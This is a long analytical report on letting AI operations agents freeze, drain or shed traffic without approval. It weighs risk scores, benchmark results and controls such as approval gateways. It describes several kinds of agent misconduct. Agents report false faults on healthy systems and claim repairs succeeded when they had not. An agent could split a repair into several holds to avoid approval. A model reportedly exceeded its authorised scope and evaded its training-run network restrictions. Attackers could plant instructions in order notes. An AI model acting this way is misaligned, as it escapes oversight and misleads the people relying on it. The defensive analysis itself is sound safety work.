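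A risk score can adapt to the situation, but only if its data is accurate, and a failing system often reports bad data. If the checkout fault also stops half the replicas from reporting their traffic, an agent considering whether to drain four replicas would see 420 requests a second instead of 840. It would calculate that the remaining eight would run at 53% of capacity and score the drain as safe, when they would actually run at 105%.

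Dai and colleagues' tests don't cover this problem, because the measurements behind the scores stayed accurate throughout. They did test wrong diagnoses, replacing the diagnosis with a random one in 30% of incidents. False remediations rose only from 11.2% to 15.1%, because the software still rejected actions that were hard to undo or disturbed many services.

The fixed list would also have allowed the mistaken drain, since it is not based on traffic. So the score is no worse than the list here, as long as it can only stop moves that the list permits. This suggests using the list to determine what the agent may do without approval, and a score to block a listed move or send it to a human, but never to authorise an unlisted one.

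Errors in the score then do limited harm. If the score is too low, the agent makes a move the list already allowed. If it is too high, the agent asks for approval it didn't need, and the checkout loses the $10,600 that a 20-minute hold would have saved on average. If the score could authorise repairs, a score that was too low could cost $60,000.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the agent must ask before making some repairs that a good risk score would correctly allow. A company can add the most useful of these repairs, one at a time, to the list of actions that don't need approval, once the team has rehearsed both making the repair and undoing it.

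## How could an agent overuse holding moves?

A list of permitted holds controls which moves an agent can make without approval, and a risk score can block a dangerous one, but neither limits how often the agent holds or for how long. An agent could satisfy both and still hold so much that the shop would be better off without the agent.

This could happen in at least six ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

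| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | The agent holds on weak suspicions, most of them wrong | Arithmetic, plus tests in which agents found faults in healthy systems |
| Scoring | A hold clears the alert and counts as a success, whatever it costs users | Gaps in how benchmarks score agents, but no proof that they lead to more holds |
| Relabelling | A repair reaches the system as a hold, or as several | Argued, with related behaviour in simulations |
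| Accumulation | Holds outlast their incidents and pile up | Arithmetic only |
| Correlation | Many agents make the same mistake at the same time | Argued only |
| Attack | Someone feeds the agent false evidence to provoke a hold | Argued, though agents do act on false claims in tests |

### Six needless holds for every useful one

A useful 20-minute hold on the checkout saves $12,000 after its own cost, and a needless one costs $2,000, so holding saves money on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 7. An agent that follows this rule perfectly will hold on alarms right at the threshold, where six out of seven holds are needless and their combined cost cancels the gain from the useful one.

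Only the weakest alarms have this ratio. Suppose the agent gets 100 alarms a week, half with a 90% chance of being real and half with a 1 in 7 chance. If it holds only on the likely ones, about 5 holds a week are needless. If it holds on all 100, about 48 are needless. The engineers then have to look into nearly ten times as many needless holds, and the shop saves no more money.

The rule also assumes that the agent correctly estimates the chance that an alarm is real. If it thinks the chance is 30% and the true figure is 5%, it will hold and lose $1,300 on average. How often an agent holds needlessly therefore depends on whether it can recognise a healthy system.

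### Finding faults in healthy systems

Most benchmarks for operations agents can't test this because they put a fault in every task. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) has 200 troubleshooting tasks on eight emulated computer networks. In 72 of them nothing was wrong, but the agent still received a trouble ticket reporting a fault. In one, users complained that their gateway kept dropping out for a few seconds, although it was stable. The agent could probe the running network with 22 tools, then had to say whether there was a fault, and where.

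The researchers tested three agents. Claude Code and SADE both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and SADE also had playbooks for common network faults. ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls, ran on GPT-5. All three diagnosed real faults well when the ticket was accurate, averaging 0.93 out of 1. On the healthy networks, they reported a fault in 17% of the runs in which they gave an answer.

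The agents usually checked the complaint and found it false. They then kept probing until they found something odd but harmless, and named that as the cause. SADE did this most often, in 24% of its answers, compared with 11% for Claude Code. Tseng and colleagues suggest the playbooks gave SADE more things to blame.

The wording of the ticket made a large difference. The researchers rewrote each false ticket in several styles and left the network alone.

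| Ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| Non-technical, sure of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% | 16% |
| Non-technical, vague and apologetic | 32% | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| Non-technical, unsure, with no names or addresses | 34% | 74% | 45% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of the runs that ended with an answer. Claude Code's 74% is misleading by itself because it ran out of turns in 49% of its runs on those tickets. Counting all of those runs, it reported a false fault in about 38%.

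A confident but wrong ticket did little harm because it gave the agent a specific claim to check. This is mildly reassuring for the checkout, where the agent mostly starts from automatic alerts that name a service and a number. But the agents in this test could only diagnose and had no power to drain anything, so we don't know whether an agent that wrongly reports a fault would also act on it. In *SREGym*, agents faced with noise tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which suggests that some would act.

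Older agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also mistook ordinary test traffic on healthy systems for faults, though those models are long out of date.

Agents have a similar weakness outside operations. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of office and household tasks, such as rebooking a flight. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but in one the agent should go ahead and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 got less than half. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping when they should.

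The 59.5% doesn't measure needless action alone, because an agent can also fail a pair by refusing when it should act. But the paired design would work well for testing holds. A benchmark could pair each failing checkout with a healthy one that looks much the same, so that an agent that held every time would score zero.

### Clearing the alert

The obvious way to judge an operations agent is by whether the alert clears, but a hold can clear an alert without helping anyone. If the checkout agent stops the failures by shedding one request in ten, the shop refuses more requests than it was losing, but a monitor that counts errors only among accepted requests would show a full recovery.

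The policy itself adds to the risk of overuse, because the agent can finish a hold alone within seconds but has to wait for approval to finish a repair. If the company selects or trains agents by how many alerts they clear without help, it will favour the ones that hold most.

This is an argument about incentives, and no published test seems to show an operations agent learning to hold in order to raise its score. Some evidence suggests that an agent's own view of its success is a poor measure. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for reliability agents, altered one task so that an outside process broke the database again about once a second and no repair could last. The agent fixed the fault and said so in all 17 runs of the normal task. On the altered task, it reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. In each of those 11 runs, it had successfully written a test record to the database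 in the second before the fault came back.

The agents honestly reported what they saw, but they checked only once, when the system happened to look healthy. The benchmark's own checks caught all 11 false reports. A company that relied on the agents' reports instead would have recorded 11 successes. The same mistake is easy to make after a hold, because the fault is still there and the symptoms may return an hour later.

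### What SRE-Marathon penalises

Most tests give an agent one fault at a time and stop when it answers, so they can't show whether it intervenes too often over a longer period. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by putting agents in charge of a running application for a nominal 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive at a rising rate during the first hour, and none arrive in the last half hour. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so about six are active at a time. The software starts the agent every two minutes with the full history of alerts, and the agent has to work out which alerts belong together, what caused them and what to do.

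For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit for linking the right alerts to an incident, a third for naming the service and the item at fault, and a third for repairing the fault while it is still active. It can only earn these in order. The benchmark halves the whole score if the agent attempts one of three forbidden operations, such as deleting the benchmark's section of the cluster.

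The researchers ran ten methods on three applications. Nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers chose partly for their low price. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and calls the model once per round, scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. The tenth method, a script with no language model, came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

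As the faults piled up, these agents wrote many more incident reports but changed the system about as rarely as before. One agent, ORBIT, never changed anything. When agents did act, they mostly chose the right service but the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. The same agent repaired half the faults in easier runs of five faults, though those runs differed in other ways too.

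Many of the actions may still have been needless. Keep-agent took 69 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 46% of them touched no service with an active fault of its own. The figure for a similar method called RAG was 47% of 68 actions. The true share of needless actions is probably lower, because these figures include actions on neighbouring services, which can sometimes cure a fault.

The benchmark hardly penalises such actions. Its intervention risk measure counts forbidden operations and actions outside the scope of the incident that the agent cited. Keep-agent's risk was 1.4% and RAG's 1.5%, although nearly half of their actions hit no live fault. The measure does not affect the main score, which changes only if the agent attempts a forbidden operation.

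No measure covers how long an intervention stays in force, either. A forgotten hold could show up only in the benchmark's count of failed and slow requests, which is scored as a percentage of the count from a run in which nobody acted. That comparison is noisy. ORBIT did nothing, so it should have scored 100%, but it scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. OpsMem took five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124.3%. RAG's 150.5% may mean that its actions hurt users, but the noise makes it hard to be sure.

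The benchmark can count a hold as a repair. It credits a repair if the agent changes an affected service and the symptom then stays absent until the benchmark removes the fault. Adding capacity that hides the symptom for ten minutes could qualify.

*SRE-Marathon* also says little about the checkout agent's four holding moves. Its 19 tools include ones for restarting, adding copies and rolling back, but none dedicated to freezing, shedding or draining.

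### Repairs under another name

An agent that may hold a system but not repair it has a reason to describe a repair as a hold. The easiest way to do this is with a pin, which becomes a rollback if the agent enters a version older than the one running. A rule that permits "pin" without approval therefore also permits rollbacks.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), which presents a design for controlling what agents can execute, describes the same weakness in approvals. An agent with permission to drain a test machine could present that permission while naming a production database as the target. If the software checks that the permission is valid but not that the target matches, the drain goes ahead.

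An agent can also relabel a repair by splitting it into several holding moves. The checkout agent could freeze the push, drain the three replicas with the new configuration, pin any new replicas to the old configuration, and then add three replicas to restore capacity. Each step passes the three tests for a holding move. At the end, all twelve replicas serving customers run the old configuration. The agent has in effect rolled back the change without the human approval that the policy requires.

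The chain is easier to reverse than a real rollback because the three drained replicas still exist. But it skips the decision that the policy leaves to humans. Nobody has judged whether the shop can do without the new configuration, and if the service looks healthy in the morning, nobody may ask. The agent can do this without intending to, since each step is a sensible response to the one before.

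No published account seems to show an operations agent doing this, but several accounts from 2026 describe models exceeding their permissions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An agent could use the same reasoning to justify relabelling a repair as a holding move. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

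OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. In a separate incident on 20 September, another OpenAI model got around the network restrictions on its training run and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

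None of these cases involved a holding move, and an operations agent with a narrow list of tools has much less room to improvise. A trade-off that Jain described is more worrying for the policy. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that she finds it hard to balance this persistence with staying in scope. Companies want an operations agent that keeps trying at 3 a.m., but such an agent can treat an approval gate as one more obstacle to get past.

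### Holds that pile up

The average number of holds in force equals the rate at which agents make them multiplied by how long each one lasts. Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000 holds a week. A week has 10,080 minutes. If each hold lasts 20 minutes, about 2 are in force at any moment. If each one takes four hours to release, about 24 are in force.

A few forgotten holds can account for most of the holds in force. If engineers release 99% of holds after 20 minutes but forget the other 1% for 30 days, the ten forgotten each week add about 43 standing holds to the original 2. A company could truthfully report a typical hold of 20 minutes while having 45 in force.

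Standing holds do the most harm when more than one affects the same service. For example, when an agent finds the checkout short of capacity at the evening peak, the cause may be a drain still in place from the afternoon. If the company has 200 services and holds are spread evenly among them, a new hold lands on a service that already has one about 1% of the time when 2 are in force, and about 12% of the time when 24 are. The real figures would probably be higher, because troubled services attract more holds.

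The agent may have no record of its own earlier holds. In *SRE-Marathon*, the ReAct agent began each round with a fresh conversation and carried over only the alerts and the incidents it had opened, with no separate record of the changes it had made. ORBIT kept such a record, so leaving it out is a design choice rather than a limit of the models.

He and Yu point out another way changes can multiply. If a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the change took effect, and may send it again. Repeating a freeze does nothing, because the push has already stopped. But if the request was "refuse 10% of current traffic" and both copies take effect, the shop refuses 19%.

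Nobody seems to have published how long agents' holds stay in force, or how many are standing at a given time.

### Many agents with the same mistake

The arithmetic so far assumes that needless holds happen independently, which may be wrong if a company builds many agents on one model. Suppose 20 services each have their own agent, and a brief slowdown at a shared payment provider gives each agent a 10% chance of wrongly draining part of its service. If the agents err independently, an average of two will do so, and the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 100,000. If they all read the signal in the same way, there is a 10% chance that all 20 drain at once. The average is still two, but a company can absorb two drains far more easily than 20.

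Zhao and colleagues list this kind of error, in which agents share one false assumption, among the risks of agents that run services. They don't cite a case of it in operations.

*FaulT-Bench* gives mixed, indirect evidence. When Tseng and colleagues repeated the same tasks, an agent's score moved by half a point or more in only 8% of cases. This suggests that an agent usually reaches the same verdict on the same evidence, although many of those verdicts were correct and so likely to be stable anyway. But SADE and Claude Code, which run on the same model, reported false faults on 34% and 74% of tickets without names or addresses. Instructions and tools seem to matter as much as the model, so the danger is greatest when a company copies one complete agent to every service.

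Agents can also cause harm together even when none of them misreads anything. In a thought experiment by He and Yu, a service has three machines and needs two to stay up. Two agents each get approval to drain a different machine. Either drain would be safe alone, but together they leave one machine and break the service. Human approval doesn't prevent this, because each approval was reasonable when someone gave it. He and Yu's own system doesn't yet handle this case, because it controls each action separately.

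### Provoking a hold on purpose

An operations agent reads logs, tickets and error messages, and strangers can write some of that text. An attacker could type instructions for the agent into the delivery-notes field of an order, and the checkout would log them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If holds need no approval, the attacker only has to fool the agent, and a successful attack takes part of the shop offline without the flood of traffic normally needed to overwhelm the servers.

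The attacker doesn't need to write instructions. In the checkout example, a partner's script caused a false alarm by sending malformed orders. An attacker could deliberately send 67 of them a second. If the agent responds by shedding one request in ten, the shop turns away about 77 genuine requests a second, more than the number of malformed orders the attacker sends.

Software can limit what a deceived agent can request. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security agent that proposes actions such as blocking an internet address. The agent supplies only the address, and a separate program checks that the input has the form of an address before writing the command. An attacker therefore can't insert their own command. But the attacker may still influence which address the agent names, and the payment provider's address would pass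 the check just as the attacker's would.

Agents also give way too easily when told they have made a mistake. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused agents of errors in correct work, and the agents often accepted the accusation and damaged the work. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this damage fell by about 72% when the software blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again, although the agents still accepted many of the accusations. A check like that applies to actions that are hard to reverse. Holds are easy to reverse by definition, so it would not stop an agent from placing one in response to a false accusation.

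He and Yu assume that an attacker can redirect an agent, and their experiments use a script in place of a deceived model, so they don't show how often such an attack would work. There also seems to be no public report of anyone provoking a hold on a live service this way.

### When needless holds are a fair price

A supporter of the policy can accept most of this and reply, with good reason, that needless holds are worth accepting to catch real faults early. Suppose the checkout agent looks into 100 complaints, of which 20 are real. It recognises all 20 and wrongly holds on 47% of the other 80, the worst average in *FaulT-Bench*. That makes about 38 needless holds, nearly two for each useful one. The needless holds cost $76,000, while the useful ones save $240,000.

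This depends on someone ending the needless holds after 20 minutes. The next table assumes that needless holds last longer because nobody is working on the incident. It assumes that useful holds still end on time because an engineer is working on it.

| How long a needless hold lasts | What it costs | Needless holds that one useful hold pays for | Hold only if a real fault is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
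| 20 minutes | $2,000 | 6 | 14% |
| 1 hour | $6,000 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | $24,000 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 8 hours | $48,000 | 0.25 | 80% |

If the 38 needless holds lasted four hours each, they would cost $912,000, and the shop would do much better without the agent. So a threshold of 1 in 7 makes sense only for a company that releases needless holds about as quickly as useful ones.

The answer also depends on the type of hold. Freezing a push that nobody urgently needs does very little harm, so six needless freezes for each useful one may be well worth it. Shedding one in ten requests from a healthy checkout for 20 minutes costs about $25,000, as much as a dozen needless holds usually cost. Drains are in between, because the harm from a needless drain depends on what else is already out of service.

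The reply also assumes that false alarms arrive at a natural rate, which the company can measure and plan for. That assumption fails during an attack, because the attacker controls how many false alarms there are.

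## What limits can keep holding moves in check?

An attacker who can trigger false alarms can make an agent hold systems as often as he likes unless something outside the agent limits it. That limit also has to work when there is no attack and the agent is wrong. Google has built a gateway for this purpose, but many other useful limits come from ordinary automation, which can also remove too many machines at once.

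### Google's safety gateway

AI Operator can't run a script itself to drain a site. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it must choose a tool from a registry of permitted ones and request the action through Google's safety gateway. The gateway turns the request into an exact plan, does a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress. If the plan passes, the gateway carries it out and keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether it worked.

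| Limit | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of permitted tools | The agent improvises a dangerous command | A permitted tool accepts a harmful setting, such as a pin to an older version |
| Dry run | The action affects more than the agent expected | Some effects appear only under real traffic |
| Open-incident check | The agent changes a system that has no reported problem | A false alarm opens an incident too |
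| Concurrent-action check | Two drains that are safe alone break a service together | A change made outside the gateway doesn't show up |
| Automatic downgrade | The agent acts alone when the risk has risen | Nobody answers the approval request |
| "Red Button" | Agents make a large outage worse | Someone must first realise that the agents are part of the problem |

The downgrade takes away an agent's permission to act alone when the gateway finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in production. But nearly every incident that justifies a hold involves an abnormal state. If the trigger is too sensitive, the agent will have to ask for approval in the incidents where waiting does the most harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the threshold, so it's hard to tell how often this happens.

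The Red Button lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval across all of Google's systems. None of these options releases a hold, so a finished drain stays in place and a paused one may leave traffic only partly moved. The button's speed also depends on how quickly people can work out what is wrong. In AWS's October 2025 outage, engineers switched off the automatic failover almost three hours after monitoring detected the health-check trouble.

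Google also wants tools that can't take down production. A drain tool built this way checks spare capacity and enforces a rate limit whether the request comes from an agent or an engineer. This would also protect against human mistakes, which matters because people chose the moves that went wrong at YouTube and Cloudflare.

### Caps on how much a hold can affect

After the October outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Envoy, a program that passes requests between the parts of a service, already has a similar cap. According to Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)*, it stops sending requests to a host after five server errors in a row, but by default it does this to at most 10% of a service's hosts.

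For the checkout, 10% of 12 replicas is 1.2, so Envoy would eject only one of the three bad replicas. Raising the cap to 25% would let it eject all three, but even at the evening peak, when the other nine would run at 111% of capacity, because a fixed percentage doesn't account for load. The cap also covers only Envoy's own ejections. If the agent drains three replicas by another route and Envoy then ejects a fourth, the checkout is overloaded even though both stayed within their limits.

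Envoy has a second limit for when many hosts look unhealthy at once. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that when fewer than 50% of hosts are available, Envoy helps prevent cascading failures by ignoring health status and sending requests to all hosts or none, depending on the operator's setting.

Suppose health checks mark seven of the checkout's twelve replicas as unhealthy. The other five can serve 500 of the 840 requests a second. If the checks are wrong, sending requests to all twelve serves every customer. If the checks are right and the seven are dead, sending requests to all twelve fails about 490 a second, while sending them only to the healthy five would fail 340, provided those five shed load properly. Sending requests to none fails every customer, but it takes the load off, which can help a service that tends to fail completely. The 50% default would take effect too late for the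 checkout, which needs nine replicas, or 75%, to carry its afternoon traffic.

Kubernetes runs software on machines called nodes. When a node stops responding, Kubernetes evicts the work there and starts it elsewhere, but it does this more slowly when many nodes look unhealthy. An agent's holds could follow the same rule, although eviction isn't itself a holding move because it ends the running copy. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes* documentation, Kubernetes normally evicts work from at most one node every 10 seconds. When at least 55% of the nodes in an availability zone (one of the separate sites that make up a cloud region) look unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer. If 60 of a zone's 100 nodes appeared to be down, clearing them would take 100 minutes instead of 10.

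If every node in every zone looks unhealthy, Kubernetes treats this as a lost connection to the nodes and evicts nothing. A gateway could apply similar reasoning to agents. If 20 agents ask to drain their services in the same minute, a shared cause or misreading is more likely than 20 separate faults.

The rule can fail in two ways. When most of the nodes really have died, customers wait ten times as long for replacements. When every node in only one zone looks unhealthy, Kubernetes goes back to evicting at full speed so that the work can move to healthy zones. But a zone that has only lost its connection to Kubernetes looks the same, so Kubernetes would start evicting work that is still running normally.

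### What happens when a hold expires

Caps limit how many machines a hold affects, but not how long it lasts. Envoy's ejections expire automatically, the first after 30 seconds, the second after 60, and so on up to a default maximum of five minutes. A host that has recovered gets its traffic back soon. If a host is still faulty when its traffic returns, it fails a few more requests before Envoy ejects it for longer.

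AWS requires an expiry time for much larger drains. A zonal shift moves an application's traffic out of one availability zone. According to AWS's *Zonal shift in ARC*, whoever starts one must set it to expire in one minute to 72 hours, and can extend it later.

An expiry prevents forgotten holds, but the company has to decide what happens when the time runs out and no human has answered.

| Default | What happens | What it risks |
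|---|---|---|
| Release | The system returns to normal operation | The fault is still there, and the failures return with nobody watching |
| Renew | The hold continues for another period | A needless hold becomes a standing hold, and a drain gets riskier as traffic rises |
| Escalate | The agent pages someone else and briefly extends the hold | The next person doesn't answer either, or gets so many pages that he ignores them |

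At the checkout's prices, renewing the hold has a lower expected cost than releasing it unless the chance of a real fault is below 14%, the same threshold as for starting the hold. If the agent is still 90% sure of a real fault, releasing costs an expected $900 a minute in failures. Renewing costs $370, made up of $270 in failures that the hold doesn't stop and $100 for the hold itself.

But the best default also depends on the move. Releasing a freeze lets the bad configuration reach the other nine replicas, so a freeze should renew by default up to a maximum length, and someone should be paged before it reaches that limit. A drain can release by default, because traffic may rise while it is in force, and because a returning replica soon shows whether it still fails. The replicas should return one at a time, to limit the harm if they still fail.

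Releasing a hold may also need a check. AWS can start a zonal shift itself, called an autoshift, when its monitoring shows that a zone is in trouble, and it ends the autoshift when it judges that the zone has recovered. AWS's *Capacity checks for practice runs* says that, for load balancers, AWS first checks that healthy hosts are spread evenly across the zones, and traffic doesn't return if they aren't. This keeps AWS from sending customers to a zone with too few machines, but it can also leave the hold in place after the zone has recovered.

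### Budgets and conflicts between agents

An agent can get around a hold's expiry by placing a new hold whenever the old one ends. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore call for rate limits on agents and circuit breakers that cut off an agent stuck in a loop. Bilal and colleagues include an execution budget in the contract they propose for each level of autonomy, but they present the contract as their own synthesis, not a tested control.

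A company could also set a budget for needless holds. For example, the checkout team could allow 200 minutes of them a week, which would cost about $20,000, and require approval for every hold once those minutes are used up. The budget should be in minutes because if the company counted holds instead, a needless eight-hour hold would use no more of the budget than a short one.

If the agent has a budget for needless holds, someone has to decide afterwards which holds were needless, which is difficult when a failure passes by itself during a hold. An attacker could also use up the budget by provoking false alarms, so that the agent has to wait for approval when the real attack begins. The company could exempt freezes from the budget, since a needless freeze usually does little harm.

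Several agents can together harm a service even if each keeps to its own budget. He and Yu argue that to prevent this, agents need a shared reservation system, and the service itself must check its minimum capacity when a change is made. In the checkout service, the first drain would reserve the spare capacity of the remaining nine replicas, leaving too little for a second agent's request to succeed.

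AWS's *Precedence for zonal shifts* states that only one shift of traffic away from a zone can apply to a resource at a time, and that a shift the customer starts outranks one that AWS starts. AWS also limits its automatic shifts to one zone at a time, according to a statement quoted by InfoQ (2024). The ranking makes sense, but a customer's forgotten shift can block a later one that AWS starts. If an engineer moves traffic out of zone A in the morning and zone B fails in the afternoon, AWS's shift away from B starts but doesn't take effect. Traffic keeps going to B until someone cancels the first shift or it expires.

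Whatever settles the conflict also has to check the system at the moment it acts. The October outage began with an out-of-date check. Several copies of an AWS program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, AWS's database service. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in use. One copy ran so slowly that another installed a much newer plan in the meantime, which the slow copy then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service in that region. A gateway could make the same kind of mistake if it checked the checkout's capacity at 5:45 p.m. and carried out the drain at 6.

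### Binding an approval to one exact action

KedgeFlow (He and Yu, October 2026) is designed to keep an agent's actions within what a person or policy approved. A trusted program outside the agent's control issues a signed grant for one action on one target, with exact parameters and an expiry time. The agent presents the grant to a gateway, which holds the credentials needed to change the system. The gateway checks the request against the grant, marks the grant as used, then sends the change. If the reply is lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and refuses a second attempt.

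Suppose the engineer approves a rollback of replicas 1 to 3 from configuration 42 to 41. The agent can't use that approval to roll back all 12 replicas, or to roll back the three again an hour later. The approval can also include the version that the engineer expects to be running. If a colleague has since installed a corrected configuration 43, the rollback fails and the correction stays in place. Similarly, the gateway could stop an agent from using a pin as a rollback by accepting a pin only when its version matches the one running.

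In He and Yu's tests of KedgeFlow, 6,560 attempts to claim 82 single-use permissions succeeded 82 times, once for each permission. When 32 requests presented the same permission at once, only one change went through. The tests ran on one computer against a mock system, so they are weak evidence of how KedgeFlow would behave during an actual outage. Under a deliberately permissive policy, the gateway carried out a harmful drain because the policy had approved it. The protection also fails if the agent can reach the system another way, for example with a password it finds in a log.

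### Rehearsing a hold

Mace's warning about unpractised tools suggests another limit, allowing only holds that the team has rehearsed. To use AWS's automatic shifts, customers must set up practice runs, in which AWS moves traffic out of one zone for about 30 minutes, about once a week, according to AWS's *How zonal autoshift and practice runs work*. Customers must also choose an alarm. If it goes off during a run, AWS ends the run and records a failure, according to AWS's *Alarms for practice runs*.

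A rehearsal can find problems that a check misses. AWS's capacity check for load balancers compares the number of healthy hosts in each zone, not how busy they are. Suppose the checkout's 12 replicas were spread evenly over three zones. The check would show them as balanced, but moving traffic out of one zone would leave the other eight replicas at 105% of capacity. A practice run would reveal this if the alarm tracked failed requests, and the team could add replicas before it had to move traffic in a real failure. AWS tells customers to keep that extra capacity running all the time and not to rely on adding machines when a shift starts.

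Rehearsals at quiet times can give false confidence. In a walkthrough on the AWS blog, the writer blocks practice runs during weekday working hours until he is comfortable with the feature. This protects customers, but successful runs at night don't show that the drain works during the day.

### The checkout under these limits

Suppose the checkout fails at 3 p.m. on a Sunday, with 840 requests a second coming in. The gateway refuses to drain replicas if that would push the remaining ones above 95% of capacity. Each hold lasts 30 minutes, after which the freeze renews by default and the drain releases one replica at a time.

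| Time | What happens | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | The agent finds that all the errors come from the three replicas with the new configuration, and pages the engineer | None needed |
| 3:02 | The agent asks to freeze the push | Allows it: the move is on the list, the incident is open and nobody else is changing the push |
| 3:03 | The agent asks to drain the three replicas | Allows it: the other nine will run at 93% |
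| 3:08 | A fourth replica shows a few errors, and the agent asks to drain it | Refuses: the other eight would run at 105%, so a human must decide |
| 3:20 | The engineer hasn't replied, and the agent pages a colleague | None needed |
| 3:33 | The drain expires with no reply | Returns one replica to service and renews the freeze |
| 3:34 | Nearly a third of that replica's requests fail, and the agent asks for a new drain | Allows it after checking capacity again |

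The test at 3:33 costs about $400, because the returning replica fails 27 requests a second for one minute. Returning all three at once would cost $1,000 a minute.

This outcome depends heavily on the 95% limit. With a limit of 90%, the gateway would have let the agent drain only two replicas, and the third would have kept failing about 27 requests a second. The refusal at 3:08 could also have been a mistake. If the fourth replica had stopped working altogether, it would have been failing 93 requests a second, while draining it would have overloaded the others by only 40 a second. Draining it would then have been better, provided that the others could shed the excess. A good capacity check therefore has to measure how much work each replica is doing, not just count replicas.

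Suppose nobody replies before the evening peak. At 1,000 requests a second, nine replicas would run at 111%, so the gateway does not renew the full drain. It lets the agent keep one bad replica out of service, since the other 11 would run at 91%. Once back in service, the other two bad replicas fail about 58 requests a second, which costs about $870 a minute. Keeping all three out would cost $1,500 a minute even if the other nine shed the excess perfectly. Renewing the full drain without rechecking capacity would have caused the more expensive failure.

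### When the gateway can't see the outage

All these decisions depend on an accurate traffic count. A gateway that missed half the traffic would allow the fourth drain. Papapanagiotou and colleagues acknowledge that their systems depend directly on good, timely production data. An outage can cut off that data just when the gateway needs it.

The gateway could compare the replicas' total with the load balancer's own count and treat a large difference as missing data. It would then be better to allow only moves whose safety doesn't depend on the missing numbers, because refusing every move would keep the agent from helping in the worst outages, and allowing every move would give no protection. For the checkout, this rule would allow the freeze, which adds no load, but not the drain.

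An agent may also record a hold that had no effect. AWS's *Best practices when you configure zonal autoshift* describes a load balancer that sends traffic to every zone because all of them look unhealthy. If AWS starts an automatic shift in that state, the traffic doesn't move. An agent that recorded the shift as successful would be wrong about where traffic was going.

Wrong data is harder to handle than missing data. AWS designed its Support Center to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond. In the October outage, the system responded with invalid answers, so the bypass never started and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A gateway that guarded only against missing data would have the same weakness.

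The gateway can also fail. KedgeFlow refuses all new actions when its shared record of permissions is unavailable. During the October outage, AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery. Those repairs took until 1:15 a.m., almost an hour and a half after the trouble began. Engineers therefore need an emergency way to act without the gateway, but a misbehaving agent could try to use it too. Google gives its agents identities separate from those of its staff, so that agents can't perform actions reserved for people. A company could reserve its emergency route for people in the same way.

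## Do humans stay in charge when they approve only the repairs?

On the Sunday when the checkout fails, before anyone answers the phone, the agent freezes the push, drains three replicas and later puts one back to see whether it still fails. When the engineer picks up, the policy requires him only to approve or reject the rollback. He has had no say in anything else, so whether he is in charge depends on how much control that decision gives him.

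### What being in charge requires

The most developed answer comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed account of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to supply one. It starts by arguing that a person does not control a system just because he has a place in its process. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on can affect the outcome, but he controls very little.

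They propose two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to them, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. One of their examples of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An operations agent that sheds buyers and crawlers alike makes the same kind of mistake, because it isn't responding to the shop's reasons, even though shedding is a permitted move.

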